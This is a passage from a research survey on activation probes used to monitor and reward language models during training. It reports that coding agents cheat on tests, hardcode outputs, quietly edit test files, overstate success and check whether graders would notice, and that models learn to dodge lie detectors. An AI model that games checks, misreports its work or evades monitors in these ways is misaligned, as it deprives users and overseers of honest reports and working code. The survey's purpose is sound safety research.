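A probe can combine evidence from many tokens instead of relying on the last one or a simple average. Max pooling takes the highest score of any token, and attention pooling learns which tokens should count most. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which both kinds held up better than standard linear probes. Wong and colleagues chose attention pooling because it was less sensitive to answer length. Their ordinary probe used attention pooling and still drifted by −0.24, so pooling is at best a partial solution.

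Lighter penalties put less pressure on the activations but may also fail to change the behavior. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold and how the penalty depended on the probe's score. The activations drifted more when the monitor made up a larger share of the reward, but the correlation was weak (−0.24, or about 6 percent of the variation). A larger share was also associated with less cheating, and this correlation was stronger. Small or infrequent penalties didn't reduce cheating at all. The heaviest penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score, caused 40 percent of runs to collapse into writing only incorrect programs.

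Dropping flagged programs from training avoided drift completely, but the model could still learn to cheat in ways the probe missed. Even with a perfect monitor, which dropped every program that truly counted as cheating, four of ten runs still learned to cheat. The training data still included failed attempts at cheating and working programs that also overwrote the tests. Dropping programs is also only a partial solution for a correctness reward, because the remaining programs still need a reward from another source.

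Making honest work more rewarding also reduced cheating. On an easier set of problems, 60 percent of unmonitored runs ended in cheating, compared with 100 percent on the standard set. Wong and colleagues then tried two tasks without code. They combined easier problems with a more sensitive threshold and dropped flagged answers. For medical advice, this reduced agreement with patients' wrong diagnoses to about the level of a model trained without an incentive to agree. For biographies, it barely reduced invented facts. The probe had caught 68 percent of answers with invented facts in its own data, but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during training.

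### Keeping a probe for evaluation only

A separate probe that never influences training can show whether the reward probe is still trustworthy. Wehner and Fritz tested this with Gemma-3-1B. For each prompt, the original model wrote five responses, and either a probe or a text classifier picked the least and the most toxic. Training then made the less toxic one more likely. The table shows how well different probes detected toxic answers afterwards:

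| Who picked the responses | Probes used for picking | Held-out probes | Newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

When one probe was used for picking, its AUC was 0.04 higher than that of the held-out probes, so judging the trained model by that probe alone would have been slightly too optimistic. The largest loss occurred when no probe was used in training, which is another case of staleness. However, each condition was run only once, and the experiment put little pressure on the probes because they never scored the trained model's responses during training.

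A held-out probe is useful only if it still works when the reward probe fails. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the drift was concentrated near the monitored layer, so a probe at a distant layer might have kept working. But it could still share the reward probe's original mistakes. The team saw such shared weaknesses in language models that judged the programs' text. After training against one of these judges, they found that its accuracy had dropped by 43 percent and that the accuracy of three judges not used in training had dropped by 30 to 34 percent. Hidden tests on a sample of programs are a more independent check because they don't depend on activations or on how convincing a program looks.

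## Does using the signal make a model more honest about its code?

A user who doesn't run a program depends on what the model says about it. A model can honestly report that its program is broken, or misdescribe how it arrived at one that works. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, cites earlier work which found that honesty (whether a model states what it believes) can be measured separately from accuracy.

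### Mistakes, overconfidence and concealment

In a narrow sense, a model is honest about a program if what it says agrees with what its activations represent. Suppose a model has written the odd-position loop and tells the user that the function works. The statement is false, but there are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | What the activations represent | What the model says |
|---|---|---|
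| Honest mistake | The loop works | It works |
| Overconfident report | The loop may or may not work | It definitely works |
| Knowing concealment | The loop fails | It works |

Tests can't show whether a model "knew" about a bug in its code, because the program is the same either way. A probe might, since it reads the activations directly. But a high error score isn't enough to show this, because the probe may be responding to difficulty or style, and the model may not use the information the probe reads.

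A probe can also detect a wrong intermediate result without predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* gave models with 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. A probe detected the altered problems with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model variants, and it also recognized kinds of errors that were missing from its training data. Yet its AUC for predicting whether the wrong result would make the final answer wrong was 0.47 to 0.53, close to chance. The four variants without extended reasoning never expressed doubt in their answers. When asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave one of two extreme values, and answers with high and low scores were wrong about equally often.

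The near-chance result rests on few failures. The published percentages are consistent with 86 problems per condition, and the wrong result lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 points, a net loss of about three to seven correct answers. Still, the experiment shows why the probe firing does not necessarily mean that the model knew its answer was wrong.

We would have better evidence of concealment if a model named the problem in its written reasoning and then left it out of its report. The same is true if the model's statements changed when only the reward for them changed, while its activations still distinguished working programs from failing ones.

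### How often do statements and signals disagree?

The code studies compare averages, and none counts how often a probe predicts failure for programs the model has labeled as working. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the internal signal outperforms the model's stated confidence. This implies that the two sometimes disagree, but stated confidence can be inaccurate without being dishonest.

When a model says that a failing program works, overconfidence is often a simpler explanation than dishonesty. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measured the average probability that models gave to the tokens of their own programs. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama's average was 0.956 for failing programs and 0.943 for working ones. If CodeLlama says that a failing program works, its claim is consistent with these high probabilities. They show no sign of hidden doubt, though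 a probe might still find some.

There is more data on coding agents, whose final reports can be compared with what they did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted to after a user challenged them. In 69.3 percent of these, the agent had overstated its success. The collection contains only claims that users noticed, so it doesn't show how common such claims are. A later admission also doesn't show that the agent internally represented the claim as false when making it.

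The clearest examples of knowing concealment come from text that agents write, not from their activations. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined about 470 episodes in which agents cheated on coding tasks. In 34 percent of them, the agent called its approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in its reasoning. In 35 percent, it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Some agents then used neutral terms in their reports, such as "compatibility value" for a special case that broke the specification.

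The behavior varies greatly between models. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes, and in 238 of them they told the user that a test contradicted the specification. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and agent software small repositories with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most combinations never took the shortcut while claiming the job was done, and the two worst did so twice. They differed more when a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Four never went along without mentioning the contradiction, while Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along every time.

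Agents that edit tests rarely mention it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) found 95 episodes in which an agent had changed a test file, and the submitted answer disclosed the change in only three. Four of the eight models never edited a test file. In some of the 95 episodes, the agent had solved the task correctly and the tests were faulty, so it omitted something the user should know but wasn't hiding broken code.

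### How a reward can teach bluffing

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) changed only the reward and measured the effect on models' statements about code. The models read a task description and a Python function, then answered CORRECT or BUGGY. A BUGGY answer had to include an input on which the function fails. The functions were MBPP reference solutions, half of them with one planted fault, so the models were judging code they hadn't written.

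Because tests can't generally prove that a program is correct, Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of b for every answer of CORRECT, whether or not it was true. They gave r for BUGGY with a valid counterexample and nothing for BUGGY with an invalid one. For the odd-position loop, answering BUGGY with the list [5, 8, 7, 1] would earn r, answering BUGGY with [7, 7], which the loop handles correctly, would earn nothing, and answering CORRECT would earn b.

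If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, looking for a bug earns p × r on average. On buggy programs, GRPO should therefore favor honesty when

p × r / b > 1

For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, p was 0.735, so r has to be more than 1.36 times b. But training also includes working programs, for which CORRECT is the right answer. Each update that favors CORRECT on a working program also makes that answer more likely on buggy ones. The full condition for a training step is

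p × r / b > 1 + κ

where κ measures this extra pull and p counts most heavily the programs on which the model still gives both answers. For the code models, the right-hand side starts at about 2. It falls as the model's answers on working programs settle, so a run can first become less honest and then recover.

The results on code fit this account:

| p × r / b | What happened to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5 |
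|---|---|
| 0.95 | Both called at most 3% of buggy programs buggy |
| 1.25 | Honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended |
| 2 | Honesty survived, and the models called 79% and 78% of working programs correct |
| 3 | They called 93% and 87% of buggy programs buggy, but only 45% and 52% of working programs correct |

Each run used a single random seed, so the exact figures are uncertain. The last row shows a risk of rewarding models for admitting errors. The models received no reward for calling a working program buggy, but the reward for finding real bugs was so large that they learned to call working programs buggy too.

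Bottman and Oblomkov used a logic task instead of code to test whether the dishonest models still represented the truth. The model had to say whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules, and the reward favored claiming that it does. They fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-3B's activations before reinforcement learning and kept it fixed. In ten models that had stopped giving the honest answer, the probe still separated problems where the statement follows from those where it doesn't, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that these models were bluffing, since they still represented the truth but no longer reported it.

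This is good evidence that training changed the models' statements more than the underlying information, but weaker evidence that the models "knew" their answers were false. Before training, the model answered almost all of these problems correctly, so a probe trained on the truth was also trained on the answer the model was about to give. The remaining difference might partly reflect a weakened tendency to give the old answer.

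An alarm based on this probe would also have failed despite the high AUC. With the original threshold, the probe's classifications matched the model's current ones on only 55 to 98 percent of the problems where a model could bluff. The scores had shifted but mostly kept their order, so one would have to reset the threshold using problems with known answers.

### Training with a lie detector

In that experiment, the probe only measured the result. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested what happens when a probe influences the training data, using conversations rather than code. In one conversation, a company's log shows that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. One prepared answer admits the incident and the other denies it. The dataset has about 65,000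 such pairs.

The procedure had three steps:

1. Train a lie detector, a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, with true labels for 5 percent of the examples.
2. Run it on the rest. A simulated reviewer gives an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1, and prefers the higher-scoring answer most of the time.
3. Train the model on these preferences, using either GRPO or direct preference optimization (DPO). GRPO has the model write new answers, which a reward model trained on the preferences scores. DPO learns only from the prepared pairs.

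The results depended on the share of lies the detector caught. These examples each use 100 prompts:

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, deception rose sharply once the detector caught less than about 70 to 75 percent of lies. A simple calculation suggests why this threshold is so high. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that can't predict which ones will earn

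2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

points per lie on average. That is more than the 1 point for the truth only if t is below one third. The models became deceptive at much higher values of t, so they must have learned which lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave always ran the detector on the original model's activations, which rules out representation drift as an explanation. DPO gave the model less opportunity to find these gaps, because it never tried out new answers.

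Penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior also reduced deception. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90 percent of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. With the weakest penalty, every answer followed the same template, which began "Responding with caution". Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90 percent of lies, a strong penalty, training on prepared answers, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labeling.

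These conditions would be hard to meet for statements about code. In the conversations, the truth is written in the prompt, so a denial is unlikely to be an honest mistake. A false claim that a program works could be an honest mistake, because whether it works isn't written anywhere. If developers labeled every such claim as a lie, they would mostly be training the detector to find broken programs. The resulting reward could make the model's statements more accurate, but it couldn't distinguish hiding a bug from not knowing about it.

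Cundy and Gleave also count an answer as deceptive only if it contradicts the conversation, so an agent that says nothing about an edited test would not count as deceptive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) gives an example of such an omission from a 1-billion-parameter model. When asked about partnerships, the model described an internship program with a company but left out the company's labor violations, which its instructions mentioned.

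Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on code from their study of deception probes in reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. According to Bottman and Oblomkov's summary, a probe for the task's own domain, refitted to the trained model, still separated cheating from honest code, while refitted probes for general deception did much worse. The general deception probe also did poorly on LeetCode problems. To detect whether an agent misreports its code, a developer therefore probably needs examples of that particular behavior.

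### Steering away from cheating

Steering could reduce the need for false reports by stopping the agent from cheating. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, tested this on 103 tasks from ImpossibleBench. The benchmark's tests contradict the task specification, so an agent can pass them only by violating it, for instance by hardcoding outputs or rewriting the tests.

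The thesis derives a "cheating direction" from contrasting examples and subtracts it from the residual stream, either only while the model reads the prompt or throughout:

| Steering | Cheating | Legitimate solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| While reading the prompt | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Throughout | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Steering only on the prompt cut cheating and legitimate solutions by about half each, as one would expect if the vector simply made the agent less capable. Steering throughout was more selective, removing about seven of eight cases of cheating and about ten of 24 legitimate solutions, but it still eliminated more legitimate solutions than cheats. Testing a random vector of the same length would show how much of either effect is specific to the cheating direction.

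On the tasks where the agent cheated most, steering on the prompt eliminated cheating and left a legitimate solve rate of 31.3 percent, while steering throughout left 6.3 percent cheating and 50 percent legitimate solutions. These figures fit a subset of only 16 tasks, so the difference is one cheat and three solutions. The thesis suggests that the model commits to cheating mainly while it reads the prompt. The results from all 103 tasks support this less clearly, because there steering throughout reduced cheating more than steering on the prompt did.

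These measurements cover the agent's actions but not its statements. An agent that cheats less has less to conceal, but steering might leave its reports on the remaining cheats as misleading as before.

### Rewarding admissions of error

A reward can favor admitting an error over hiding it, which is a reason for optimism. The retraction training by Prasad and colleagues did this for factual claims, using probes to score the admissions. For code, a counterexample makes an admission easy to check, and checking it matters. On their logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov compared rewarding valid proof with giving rewards at random, at the same average rate. In nine pairs of runs where the reward initially favored bluffing, honesty persisted in five runs with a real check and in none with random rewards. With the real check, the models had learned to produce valid proof more often, and honesty eventually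 earned more reward than bluffing.

A developer can also start with a large reward for honest answers and reduce it later. On harder logic problems, models trained this way stayed at least 67 percent honest under a reward that, without the larger starting reward, reduced honesty to between 4 and 15 percent.

A probe could score a model's admissions that its code is faulty when nobody has a counterexample, but a weak probe would reward many false alarms. Suppose half of 100 programs fail, and a probe flags 60 percent of the failing programs and 40 percent of the working ones. If the model were rewarded for calling every flagged program faulty and did so, 30 of its admissions would be right and 20 would be wrong. The model would be honest in the narrow sense that its admissions match the internal signal, but it would still mislead the user about 20 working programs.

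Jiang and colleagues compared their activation-based penalty for cheating with one based on the model's self-report. The self-report was much less precise, giving honest, passing solutions an average cheating score of 0.30, compared with 0.007 for the activation-based detector. Yet training worked about equally well with both. After longer training, the cheating rate was 0.8 percent with the self-report and 1.0 percent with the detector. Honest solutions made up 16.8 and 21.5 percent of attempts, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Penalizing self-reports has a drawback for honesty, because the model can also avoid the penalty by no longer admitting that it cheated.

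### Monitors in current use

Developers can also use activations to check a model's statements without training on the result. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic is putting more work into this because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

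*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation as close to the original as possible. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool pointed to cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and other methods supported these findings.

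Such a description could be more useful for code than a probe's score because it might mention, for example, that a loop starts at the wrong position. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a plausible description of a bug could still be false. The published audit looked for safety-relevant behavior, and the tool's ability to detect false statements about code remains untested.
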